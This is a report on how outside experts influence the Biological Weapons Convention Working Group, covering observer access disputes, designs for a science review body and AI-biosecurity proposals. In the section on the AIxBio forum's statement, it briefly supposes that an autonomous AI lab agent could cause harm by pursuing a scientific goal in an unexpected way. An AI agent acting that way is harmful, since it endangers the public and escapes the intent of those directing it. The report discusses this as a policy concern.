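# Civil society and expert input on science and AI review in the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group

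## The treaty, its Working Group and how outside experts take part

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force on 26 March 1975 and had 189 member states by August 2025. Since 2023, those states have used a Working Group to negotiate measures to strengthen the treaty. The measures include the science mechanism, a permanent arrangement for reviewing relevant science and advising governments about it. The Working Group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026).

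Only states take part in the decisions, but research institutes, non-governmental organisations, science academies and university researchers have all tried to influence them by proposing designs for the science mechanism, warning about artificial intelligence (AI) and keeping a public record of the meetings. The rules of procedure let these groups attend, and custom governs almost everything else about their participation.

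### What the BWC bans and what it lacks

BWC members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological weapons, according to *The Next 50 Years* (2025) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans their use. The BWC relies on what specialists call the general purpose criterion instead of a list of forbidden germs. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who has followed BWC meetings for two decades, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless its holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a laboratory may keep a pathogen for vaccine research, but only in an amount that such research could explain. The criterion also covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has yet discovered,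 so a new technique does not create a gap in the ban. New science does change where the dangers lie and how anyone would spot a breach.

The treaty is weakest at detecting breaches. The BWC is the only core treaty on weapons of mass destruction without a verification system to check whether states comply. This is partly because of biology. Inspectors at a chemical or nuclear plant can compare the material going in with the material coming out, but living organisms reproduce and die, as Guthrie points out in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). NTI adds that biotechnology is used throughout the ordinary economy, and that more of it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends than the technologies under comparable treaties. An expert study identified 21 possible verification measures in 1993, and negotiations on a binding protocol followed but failed in 2001. States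 still exchange annual declarations about relevant facilities and activities. In 2024, 113 states filed one, about 60 per cent of the membership, but delegations broadly accept that the declarations are not detailed enough to judge compliance.

The BWC also has no standing scientific body, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a Scientific Advisory Board. Article XII requires the Review Conference, which meets about every five years, to take new scientific developments into account. In practice, each conference has looked at them only briefly, and many states now consider this process too slow.

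The treaty also has a small staff, with four people and about $2.1 million a year in the UN's Implementation Support Unit as of March 2025. NTI compared the unit that month with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose 2025 budget was roughly $94 million. One of the unit's four posts is temporary, running from 2023 to 2027. In October 2025, the Working Group's chair proposed expanding the unit to seven people. By February 2026, delegations had agreed on the paragraph about expansion but left the number of new posts blank.

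### The mandate and the two mechanisms

The Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group in 2022 and opened it to all member states. Paragraph 8 of the conference's decision gave the group seven topics: cooperation and assistance, science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for states facing a biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The group received 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. It works by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. The conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but it missed that date. It reports to the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, unless states call a special conference sooner.

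Two further paragraphs are separate from the seven topics. Paragraph 18 calls for a mechanism to support peaceful cooperation under Article X of the treaty (the cooperation mechanism). Paragraph 19 is the origin of the science mechanism, whose task is to "review and assess scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" and to advise member states. Several of Guthrie's scene-setting reports, including one from August 2026, swap the two paragraph numbers. The chair reproduced the conference's wording in full in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an October 2025 version of the evolving text known as the draft report.

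Paragraph 19, on science review, is short because negotiators removed detail from each new version in the final week of the 2022 conference as they looked for text every state could accept, according to CBW Events. States therefore began work in 2023 with an instruction to develop a science body but no description of one, which left plenty of room for outsiders to propose designs. Some states also read "decides to develop" to mean that the decision in principle had already been made and only the details were left to negotiate.

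The draft report describes a hybrid arrangement with an open body and a small expert one. Every member state may nominate one expert to the Review Group, which broadly reviews the chosen topics. The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 experts serving in a personal capacity, studies the same topics and writes findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups can take on narrow technical questions. The arrangement is advisory, with no power to decide policy.

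The two mechanisms are linked politically, although paragraphs 18 and 19 do not make either depend on the other. The link comes from a bargain in the treaty. States gave up biological weapons and accepted controls on hostile uses of biology. In return, under Article X, the treaty must not hamper peaceful biology, and members have a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Many developing countries see Article X as a large part of the BWC's purpose, and agreement to create a cooperation mechanism was key to reaching consensus in 2022. By August 2025 Guthrie judged that states were unlikely to adopt either mechanism without the other. A year later, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he described delegates reordering paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

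This exposes the science mechanism to disputes that have little to do with science. At the August 2026 session, states were still divided over sanctions, whether importing countries could challenge the refusal of an export licence, and who might pay into the cooperation fund. Any paragraphs delegations have accepted are only provisionally agreed and lapse if the full text fails. Guthrie also heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thought the Geneva Protocol was the obvious choice and noted that it has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance two mechanisms there.

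### Who the outside contributors are

"Civil society" is a loose label for the outside experts who take part. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), for example, is an autonomous research institute inside the United Nations, not a campaign group, and it works closely with the treaty's own staff, the Implementation Support Unit. UNODA (2026) listed twelve side events (talks and panels held alongside the official meeting) for the August 2026 session. UNIDIR organised three of them, two jointly with the Unit.

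NTI, the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) are outside the UN. NTI publishes analysis and brings young specialists to Geneva. BWPP is best known in these negotiations for *Daily Reports from BWC Meetings*, which Guthrie has produced in conjunction with it since 2006. GCSP is an independent foundation that trains officials and runs exercises, but it still has ties to governments. In 2026 it worked with the Implementation Support Unit on a workshop and a tabletop exercise about responding to biological attacks, as part of a project with American funding.

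Scientific institutions and university researchers bring a different kind of authority to the talks. The InterAcademy Partnership links national science academies, and the International Science Council brings together academies and scientific unions. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London is among the academics who appear most often in and around BWC meetings. In August 2026 she spoke on disinformation at an event co-organised by the Canadian government. Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council joined a UNIDIR panel that month on what the science mechanism could learn from other advisory bodies. The same programme included think tanks such as RAND, and AI companies sent speakers to a briefing by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

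### Rules, access and the dispute over speaking

Rule 44 of the rules of procedure governs everyone who is not a member state. Its fourth paragraph covers intergovernmental organisations and its fifth covers non-governmental ones, including research institutes. Neither paragraph provides for oral statements. The rules have not changed since the First Review Conference, but states have used a series of informal understandings to gradually allow more than the text does.

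Russia no longer accepts those understandings. The dispute began at the 2022 Review Conference, where Russia interrupted a statement by NATO, and intensified once the Working Group began its substantive sessions. In August 2023, Russia objected when the chair gave the floor to the European Union, and a planned 15-minute pause for consultations lasted nearly two hours (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2023). Earlier that day, the chair had proposed that all types of observers could comment after states had given their views, and nobody had objected. In December, Russia suggested that international organisations should address BWC meetings only in informal settings. Two delegations opposed the idea and none supported it, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

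At the annual Meeting of States Parties later that month, Russia said it would adopt the rules of procedure only if states applied them exactly as written, especially the paragraphs on observers. The meeting closed without adopting any rules or a programme of work, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project recorded that non-governmental organisations had no opportunity to speak. In February 2026, Russia again objected to observers addressing meetings. Attendees in 2023 mostly attributed the dispute to geopolitics, and its main targets do seem to have been NATO and the EU. Non-governmental experts were also affected because their speaking time depended on the same customs.

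They still have some of that time. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) set aside an "informal session for NGO statements" in December 2025, which avoids the question of who may address the formal meeting. The chair can also invite outsiders to speak. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand and a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders, told delegates by video at the August 2025 session that the treaty lacked independent verification, stable funding and dedicated technical capacity.

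Most outside input arrives in writing or during lunch breaks. Written proposals can follow the negotiation closely. *Reflections and a Call for Action*, a youth report by Sasi Kumar, Chinchilla-Adell and colleagues drafted alongside the December 2025 session, inserts its own wording in square brackets into numbered paragraphs of the Working Group's draft report, much as a delegation would. One insertion would create a private channel for states to raise suspicions with each other until a verification system exists. Such papers leave little trace in the official record. In its account of the Working Group's own proceedings, the October 2025 draft report credits states' working papers and technical briefings by intergovernmental organisations, but lists non-governmental bodies only as having attended.

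Side events and briefings allow real discussion, but only if delegates can attend. In August 2026 nearly all of them took place during the lunch break or before the morning session, and at least two overlapped every day of the meeting. A delegate attending alone could have heard at most half the programme.

Informal consultations matter more, since much of the wording is worked out there. Observers are admitted case by case. As a rule, Guthrie does not name the closed or semi-closed meetings that observers have been able to attend, but he recorded that all the informal consultations in the first part of the August 2025 session were open to them. The question of access came up directly in one of these, when states were discussing who should take part in a proposed new group on verification. Russia remarked that the non-governmental observers were still in the room and had supplied more papers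 to the session than the states had. Other delegations replied that experts would be more useful if they could do more than submit papers, for instance by joining interactive meetings.

Russia's comparison is less striking than it sounds. States submitted at least 26 working papers in August 2023, when they were still setting out their positions. Two years later they were arguing over a text from the chair, and Guthrie's reports on the first days of the session mention only three national papers. A count of papers also does not show that anyone used them. The other delegations had the better argument about science advice in particular, because much of the value of such advice comes from experts answering follow-up questions, which they cannot do in a written submission.

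Access then narrowed as the negotiations became more detailed. For most of the working day on both 19 and 20 August 2026, delegations negotiated in small closed groups, one of which was devoted to the science mechanism. This arrangement was awkward for small states as well as for observers. Some delegations told Guthrie privately that they could not follow everything, and a number had only one person available most of the time.

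In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (1 September 2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix accept that legal responsibility for the treaty lies with states but argue that states should not work in isolation. They write that non-governmental organisations can translate technical developments into terms that delegations can act on, develop practical tools for reporting and national implementation, and point out gaps. They add that these organisations can also broaden participation, because many delegations lack the staff and money to engage on equal terms.

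NTI is describing its own line of work here, so its claim deserves some caution, but the need is real. In February 2026 CBW Events estimated that national delegations included only a handful of the diplomats whom various organisations had prepared on science advice before the 2022 conference. The rest had left through routine changes of posting. Guthrie is also an observer with an interest in access, but the turnover of diplomats is easy to check. Member states can also help meet the need with their own experts. A sponsorship programme funded by the EU and five governments brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August 2026 session as participants from member states.

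If states create the science mechanism, the argument over access will continue inside it. Under the October 2025 draft, its bodies would meet in closed session, and outside observers would need written approval from the mechanism's chair and could submit their views in writing. A temporary working group could invite specialists from universities or industry to contribute to its meetings. In February 2026 delegates were debating a clause that would admit only citizens of BWC member states as observers, and Australia asked whether that made sense for someone sent by the World Health Organization. By contrast, under the October draft, a foundation, university, company or non-governmental organisation that paid at least 20 per cent of the cooperation fund's target would have had the right to speak in the committee overseeing the fund. States were still contesting this provision in August 2026.

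## Designs for a science review body, 2019 to 2025

Argentina proposed a system for periodically evaluating science under the BWC in 1980, and other governments returned to the idea over the next four decades without agreeing on a version. In the meantime, states relied on a brief look at new science at each Review Conference and on expert meetings in between. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) held a roundtable on science advice in 2016 and described the faults of the expert meetings in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016). States fixed the topics up to five years ahead. Non-specialists and policy arguments took up too much of the discussion, and it was hard to get visiting scientists to explain what their advances meant for the treaty.

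Only twelve states submitted working papers on science or science advice between the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences, along with the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc that includes most developing countries (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025).

In *Models of scientific and technological review for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a 2019 viewpoint in the Nonproliferation Review, Nicholas G. Evans compared four ways of organising a review: standing advisory boards, ad hoc working groups, peer review and wikis (shared pages that many contributors can edit). He argued that a review should range widely, draw on diverse sources and be open about its methods and data, and he favoured a hybrid that could meet all these conditions. In the negotiations, "hybrid" has since taken on the narrower meaning of an open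 body for all states joined to a small committee. The later designs deal mostly with membership and procedure, and none uses a wiki.

### What UNIDIR asked the member states

UNIDIR produced the most detailed design work before the 2022 conference, in a joint project with the German government and the Implementation Support Unit. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) reviewed 20 advisory bodies in other fields, interviewed 19 people with direct experience of such bodies, and invited all 183 states then in the treaty to answer a survey. Germany had proposed its own design in 2019, so it was not a neutral partner.

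Forty-two states replied, and 39 of them called a science mechanism "essential" or "important". The other three objected that it made no sense without verification, or before states had created an institution for cooperation under Article X. But fewer than a quarter of the members had answered, and the Western Group supplied 17 of the replies, nearly as many as the 18 from the much larger Non-Aligned group. Revill and colleagues warn that the results are illustrative and not statistically representative.

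Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher, read the survey sceptically in The Trench's *Staring at disarmament's Rubik Cube* (2021). He distinguished agreement on the form of a science body from agreement that the treaty needed one. Governments had plenty of designs to choose from, he argued, but neither the survey nor a series of official webinars had revealed the political will or the trade-offs that would bring every state to accept the body in principle. He saw room for a trade with Article X but expected that a compromise would probably take more, perhaps including concessions unrelated to science review. He also pointed out that even a state with no interest in a science body could trade its consent for something it did want. In 2022 states decided to develop a science review mechanism and an Article X mechanism side by side.

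The Article X dispute also reappeared in states' survey answers about what the science body should cover. All 41 states that answered the question wanted it to look at the risks of new science, and 37 wanted it to look at the benefits. But 16 of 17 Non-Aligned respondents thought it important or essential for the body to address international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 in the Western Group.

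Someone also has to decide what the experts study. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general usually puts questions to the Scientific Advisory Board and passes its answers to the states. The BWC has no director-general, so Revill and colleagues at UNIDIR set out five options for who could choose the topics: the annual meeting of states, the Review Conference, an intermediary body, the chairs of the annual meetings working with the Implementation Support Unit, or the experts themselves. A Review Conference is slow, and one objection there can block a topic. Leaving the choice to the experts would be most flexible, but Revill and colleagues doubted that states would accept it.

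On other points the respondents leaned one way without settling the matter:

- **Leadership.** Of 40 states, 23 wanted the experts to elect their own leaders and 14 wanted states to appoint them.
- **Ways of working.** Half of those who answered preferred two meetings a year. Asked how to handle disagreement, 24 of 40 supported putting minority views in the final report, and 16 supported voting.
- **Independence.** Explicit instructions to stay technical had the support of 31 of 39 states. Only 24 supported declarations of competing interests.
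- **Support.** Seventeen of 40 wanted a new full-time post in the Implementation Support Unit, which then had three staff. Five thought those three could cope.
- **Outputs.** Nearly all, 37 of 38, rated recommendations important or essential, though the study found it unclear how states meant to use them.
- **Funding.** Half of the 40 favoured a mix of compulsory and voluntary contributions, and ten favoured voluntary money alone. A member of a UN environment panel told the interviewers that uncertain funding had made long-term planning difficult there.

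### A small body, an open one or both

States disagreed most about membership. In the survey, 23 favoured a limited number of experts and 12 favoured some form of open participation. Both the Western and the Non-Aligned groups were split. Russia had proposed a committee of 20 in 2016, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a forum of 21 in 2019. The United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Norway wanted a body to which every state could nominate experts. Sweden had also supported this approach in 2016, before it joined the proposal for a forum of 21.

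The best argument for a small body is that people who serve together for several years come to understand the treaty and the diplomats who use their advice, and can agree on a text. Attendance at an open meeting changes, and governments can send whomever they like, including people who will defend a national position. But 20 or 25 people cannot cover all the relevant science, and somebody has to choose them. A small board is not necessarily independent either. The study cites research on the chemical weapons board which found that some members kept very close ties to their national delegations.

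Supporters of an open body argue on principle that all states have the right, in one survey respondent's words, "to participate in any discussion under the convention". A large group also has practical advantages, because it covers more fields and can take up an unexpected topic without first recruiting for it. Scientists from countries with little biotechnology would meet colleagues they could work with afterwards, which would help fulfil Article X.

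Revill and colleagues thought the choice between a small board and an open meeting was less stark than it looked, because a small board would probably need working groups of outsiders to fill the gaps in its knowledge, and an open meeting would not necessarily attract experts from every state. Their hybrid starts with an open week of technical discussion. Someone in the Implementation Support Unit writes a factual report on it. A committee of 20 then turns the report into short briefings, draws out the implications and, where appropriate, makes recommendations, which its leaders present to the annual meeting of states. They estimated the cost of all three options as follows.

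| | Limited | Open | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 20–30 experts nominated by states | One or two experts from each interested state | An open meeting, then a committee of 20 |
| Meetings each year | One week, then three days | One week | One open week, then three days for the committee |
| Travel | $166,150 | $82,400 | $155,408 |
| Rooms and translation | $50,360 | $48,050 | $55,885 |
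| One staff post | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| Total | $405,090 | $319,030 | $399,873 |

These figures are a weak basis for choosing among the models. The same staff post is the largest item in each. Moving the limited model's second meeting online would cut its total to $329,630, about $10,600 more than the open model. The open model is also cheap partly because most governments would pay for their own experts, a cost that the table leaves out. The estimates are rough. A week in Geneva for 20 experts from poorer countries is listed at $82,400 under the open model and $77,400 under the hybrid, and no total includes interpretation. Any of the three would cost many states less than $100 a year if split according to the usual scale of contributions.

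The hybrid gains breadth from the open meeting and continuity from the committee, and every state has a seat in at least one of them. But it takes more organising, advice passes through two bodies before it reaches diplomats, and the committee depends on what the open meeting covers. Someone also still has to choose the committee's members. UNIDIR gave that job to the chair of the annual meeting, an arrangement that states later bargained over at length.

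### The trial in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, working with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, tested the hybrid. The organisers had planned one meeting but decided they needed a separate one for each body. The meeting for the open body took place online on 14 November 2023, with the same agenda in the morning and the afternoon so that people across the world could join. The meeting for the small body took place in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 experts from 32 countries and 20 online observers.

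The organisers chose AI in the life sciences as the test subject. After three briefings and a plenary discussion, the experts split into two groups, which answered the same four questions on how AI might help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it might help or harm security. Some participants took the roles of chair, vice-chairs and rapporteurs, as in a real body. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States acted as science adviser and drafted the report overnight, a job that the organisers thought would take an established board about a month. The participants then corrected the draft and endorsed it informally, but did not try to write recommendations.

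The InterAcademy Partnership's technical report *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) treats AI-assisted protein design as the capability most immediately relevant to the BWC, because tools that help design a drug might also help design a toxin or an infectious protein. Participants also considered large language models highly relevant. They stressed that AI produces digital designs, and that making a biological agent still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. At the time, they knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI. Some worried that excitement about AI would draw attention away from traditional pathogens, which might be easier for an attacker to use.

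The benefits they listed include faster vaccine development, earlier warning of outbreaks, screening of DNA orders and help summarising the declarations that states exchange. The report found both that AI could reduce inequality between rich and poor countries by spreading information and that it could increase it because using the tools well takes money and expertise. It explains that the optimistic discussion had left out those requirements.

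Parts of this assessment soon became outdated. For example, the experts listed several limits of AI, including that models could not reason their way to research questions or hypotheses, which is no longer true. They expected such limits to ease and wanted a continuous review of AI trends, possibly as a standing item on the science mechanism's agenda. They also suggested a temporary working group and a plain-language primer for member states. In 2025 and 2026, experts made more specific proposals on AI.

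The organisers assessed the method separately in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024). They concluded that the hybrid "is not a political compromise" and that each of its bodies made a distinct contribution, with the open one narrowing the subject and the small one examining it closely. They advised states to settle in advance how to select members, choose topics and balance openness with confidentiality. They also found, as a small practical point, that name tags should show a person's name but not their country.

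The trial supports the more modest conclusion that a varied group of scientists can produce a balanced account of a difficult subject in two days. The organisers did not test a single body for comparison, so they could not show that two bodies work better than one. According to their technical report, the groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the online meeting had in November, which weakens the claim that the two bodies made distinct contributions. Only people the organisers had invited could attend the "open" meeting.

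The exercise also lacked the politics of a real review body. Diplomats attended only as observers. The organisers chose the subject and most of the experts, drawing on academies and their own contacts, whereas in the real body governments would nominate the members and argue over the topics. Because the exercise produced no recommendations, nobody had to defend wording that might embarrass a government, and no state had to decide what to do with the advice. Two days was also too short to show whether members would stay independent over several years.

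### Working methods and political conditions

The later papers largely assumed the hybrid model or did not address the choice of model. Jaroslav Krasny, a UNIDIR researcher writing in a personal capacity for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, focused more on what it would take to create any body at all. In *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Krasny (2024) judged that states were unlikely to create a science mechanism without progress on the cooperation mechanism, and expected that agreement would require a package reflecting every state's interests. UNIDIR had made a similar point about a package in 2021, but its options each added only one post, while Krasny argued that any new activities would require a significant expansion of the Implementation Support Unit's staff and budget. He also thought the science body could assess tools that inspectors might one day use, which could appeal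 to supporters of verification.

The International Science Council's paper was the most closely connected to the negotiation. The Council set up an expert group in August 2024, which held two online discussions with the diplomats helping the Working Group's chair on science. By then the draft already included the two-body structure, so Forman and colleagues concentrated on making it work. The detail in their paper is more useful than its seven broad recommendations: create the body, set priorities, scan for future developments, learn from the states that use the advice, be transparent and inclusive, support the norm against biological weapons, and communicate clearly with policymakers.

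They wanted states to be able to send questions to the body at any time, because a list of topics set every year or every five years could not keep up with the science. They also argued that the chair and vice-chairs should be scientists, and suggested that governments find their nominees through open calls to their national research communities. UNIDIR's limited model had relied on a list set every five years, though two chairs could consider additions.

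The paper proposes that the experts score each topic from 1 to 5 on criteria such as relevance to the treaty, novelty, urgency, potential for weaponisation and potential benefit. The scores would give the Reporting Committee a defensible reason for taking up one subject before another. The choice would still be political, because the paper sets no weights, and a state that cares most about benefits would rank the topics differently from one that cares most about weapons. The paper is also unclear about who does the scoring. In one passage the whole Review Group contributes, and in another the Reporting Committee applies the scoring matrix to what it receives.

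Forman and colleagues refined UNIDIR's proposal to include minority views. They argued that governments might dismiss a dissenting opinion if they knew the scientist's nationality, so the report should explain what remains unresolved without giving nationalities, and make recommendations only where the experts agree. That would protect individual scientists, but it could leave the most contested subjects without recommendations. UNIDIR would have sent the open meeting's full technical report to every state, whereas Forman and colleagues suggested that states might get a procedural report from the Review Group, with the detailed version going to the Reporting Committee. This arrangement would give states something easier to read, but it fits poorly with their own call for transparency.

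In November 2025, Saric, Invernizzi and three colleagues, including Filippa Lentzos, placed the science mechanism within a wider strategy in *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*. They called for coordinated work on four priorities: responsible conduct in the life sciences, scientific advice for the BWC, training and laboratory capacity, and science communication, including the rebuttal of disinformation. They compared the proposed mechanism to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a source of timely evidence for policymakers, but did not say how large their mechanism should be or who should choose its members.

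UNIDIR had costed a new institution, but Saric and colleagues wanted the review body to draw on existing networks. They named the Spiez Convergence, a biennial conference in Switzerland on trends in the life sciences, and the roster of experts and laboratories that the UN Secretary-General can call on to investigate alleged biological or chemical attacks. Both could supply people and contacts quickly. However, the roster exists for investigations, and its experts may not be the right people to judge where a technology is heading.

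Cédric Invernizzi, a co-author, leads the Spiez conference. He had also commented on drafts of UNIDIR's study and served as a vice-chair in Trieste. Forman was science adviser in Trieste before becoming lead author of the International Science Council's paper. The agreement among these designs is therefore less independent than one might infer from the number of publications.

The strategy's most distinctive contribution is its attention to the countries that would have to supply the experts. It describes how Kenya, with support from South Africa and Switzerland, brought in scientists and laboratory managers from 37 institutions to help prepare its BWC declaration. Botswana submitted its first declaration in 2022 and now advises its neighbours. The strategy also recommends that foreign ministries train diplomats in biology and appoint science attachés. UNIDIR's budgets would pay for a scientist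 from a poorer country to fly to Geneva, but a government also needs to know which scientist to send and have someone at home who can use the advice.

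## Expert warnings and proposals on AI, 2025 and 2026

AI was the test topic at the Trieste trial in February 2024. By the Working Group's August 2025 session, outside experts were treating it as a problem for the treaty in its own right. On 13 August, the day delegations took up science and technology, NTI held a side event on the risks where AI and biology overlap (NTI, 2025). According to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025), the speakers were Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They discussed a recent statement from the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI had launched to bring together AI developers, biologists and policymakers.

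### The forum's warning and the evidence for it

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* starts with benefits that the Trieste experts had also listed, such as new vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks. It then warns that AI could make attacks easier by supplying knowledge and troubleshooting help. AI could also increase the maximum harm if design tools produced pathogens more transmissible or virulent than any in nature. The statement says this could become feasible "within the next few years" without sufficient guardrails. It adds that the same tools could weaken defences such as outbreak surveillance, medical treatments and the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

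They pay particular attention to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. When they wrote, agents for the life sciences were improving quickly at generating hypotheses and designing experiments, and were starting to connect to laboratory robots. Such an agent could create a risk even without a malicious user if it pursued a scientific goal in an unexpected way.

More than 35 people had signed the statement when NTI announced it in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, who addressed the Working Group by video that week. Staff of the AI company Anthropic and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience also signed, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre. All signed as individuals.

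The statement is a collective judgement and cites no studies. It is based on the fact that AI models could already design single molecules, including toxins and proteins found in pathogens. The signatories expected AI to design whole viral genomes later, and it soon did. James Lewis reports in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that American researchers used AI to design new viruses in August 2026. Those viruses infect only bacteria, so they do not show that AI can design a human pathogen, but they support the signatories' view of where the technology was heading.

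According to NTI, less than 3 per cent of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. It wants governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, life science funders to consider biosecurity when they award money, and governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

Sana Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, separates biological design tools from large language models because the design tools pose a different kind of threat. They could help someone develop a novel pathogen or get around existing countermeasures. The International Science Council (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, concludes that this kind of threat makes watchlists of pathogens and inspections of facilities increasingly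 inadequate. Although the ban itself does not depend on a list, many of the practical controls do, and their lists cannot include organisms that do not yet exist.

### Briefings and proposals for the draft text

The forum's statement does not mention the BWC, and NTI's recommended actions could apply with or without the treaty. UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit linked the subject more closely to the negotiation through a joint series of online briefings. According to UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, the organisers wanted to turn complex technical trends into policy options and to support the diplomats who assist the Working Group's chair on science.

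UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes the session on AI design tools held on 26 November 2025, twelve days before the Working Group met again. A session on 4 December covered the overlap between cybersecurity and biosecurity, the subject of UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025). On 5 February 2026 the series turned to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, many of them general-purpose. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the speakers as Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse again, and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. They discussed how risk-based regulation, early oversight and international cooperation might reduce the dangers without obstructing peaceful biology. The organisers asked for concrete problems and ways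 to address them rather than a survey of trends.

The most specific proposals came from the November session. UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* sets out what three of the session's speakers wanted states to do. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tied each of her requests to a numbered paragraph of the October 2025 draft report.

Under the draft, the science mechanism would review "Broad Themes". Nelson's main request is that states specify AI and the life sciences as the first theme when they create the mechanism. AI models change within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, so Nelson does not want states to spend another year after that deciding what the mechanism should study. Such a delay is a real possibility, given how long states have already argued over the mechanism's design.

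The draft also encourages states to test verification measures voluntarily. Past trials have mostly been physical, such as mock inspections. Nelson proposes a digital exercise in which states would use AI to search trade data and public information for signs of a simulated violation. It would be cheaper to organise than an inspection, and the results could go to the proposed working group on verification. It would also meet an objection from August 2025, when some states discussing verification raised concerns about any use of "open sources", although CBW Events noted that nobody distinguished between the many kinds. An exercise with invented data would be a low-risk way to find out which sources states could accept. The draft's current wording already allows willing governments to run one.

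On cooperation, Nelson wants states to clarify that "equipment" includes cloud computing and paid access to AI models on secure servers. Many countries lack the specialised chips that modern biology increasingly requires. Remote access would give their scientists computing power without shipping hardware or publishing sensitive models. The October draft of the BWC Working Group already covers "technology, equipment, materials" and scientific information, so the clarification would mainly make such requests harder to dismiss. But a provider can withdraw remote access at any time, so governments that resent export controls may see it as another form of dependence. The money would also have to come from a fund that relies on voluntary contributions.

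Nelson's last proposal would extend codes of conduct to people who work in AI and computational biology. The draft welcomes the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code for scientists, which Nelson considers excellent but too focused on laboratory work. AI engineers often have no biosecurity training, and Nelson wants comparable codes to cover how they train and release biological models. The draft's phrase "relevant national professionals" could already include them. If the draft named them, governments would know whom to approach, but the codes would remain voluntary.

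Geoffrey Otim, who founded SynBio Africa, proposed a common safety framework for AI design tools, aligned with the BWC. It would harmonise safety filters, define forbidden areas, set access levels by risk, and establish what developers should do and what auditors should expect of them. Otim also wants it to guarantee researchers in the Global South access to protected versions of beneficial tools. The proposal goes well beyond the October draft, which encourages states to develop national measures suited to their own circumstances. Common standards would make it harder for a user to evade one country's controls by using a tool from another. Otim does not specify who would write the standards or carry out the audits, and the treaty's staff of four could not do this work.

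Zakaria's request is more modest and is worded like a paragraph ready for insertion. States would ensure that the science mechanism's findings, including those on AI design tools, reach governments promptly and openly enough to guide assistance under Article X. A government could then request help with a weakness in its own controls before anyone exploited it. Under the October draft, the committee in charge of cooperation projects must already work with the science mechanism, but mainly to identify discoveries that create new opportunities for cooperation. Zakaria would add security gaps to that work. Of the three panellists' proposals, this one probably requires the least of states, because it relies on bodies they are already negotiating and makes assistance voluntary.

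### AI as a help to the treaty

President Trump drew much more attention to using AI for verification on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration intended to use AI to help uphold the ban on biological weapons. NTI's response, *NTI Supports Tech-Driven Solutions to Modernize BWC Compliance*, welcomed the announcement but argued that technology would work only as part of a broader strategy. It called for better annual declarations, an international process for assessing countries' compliance, a stronger Implementation Support Unit and a formal science review. NTI had already recommended using AI to identify signs of illicit weapons work, and was pursuing a pilot project to test methods.

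Filippa Lentzos was more cautious in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025). Emma Ohlson of Pace University read the statement on 17 October to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, not to the Working Group. Lentzos thinks AI can help find patterns in research and production, spot anomalies in data and analyse public information, but she does not think it can replace declarations, consultations between governments or, where necessary, site visits. She cites a study by King's College London and the verification NGO VERTIC that concluded that no single measure can ensure compliance.

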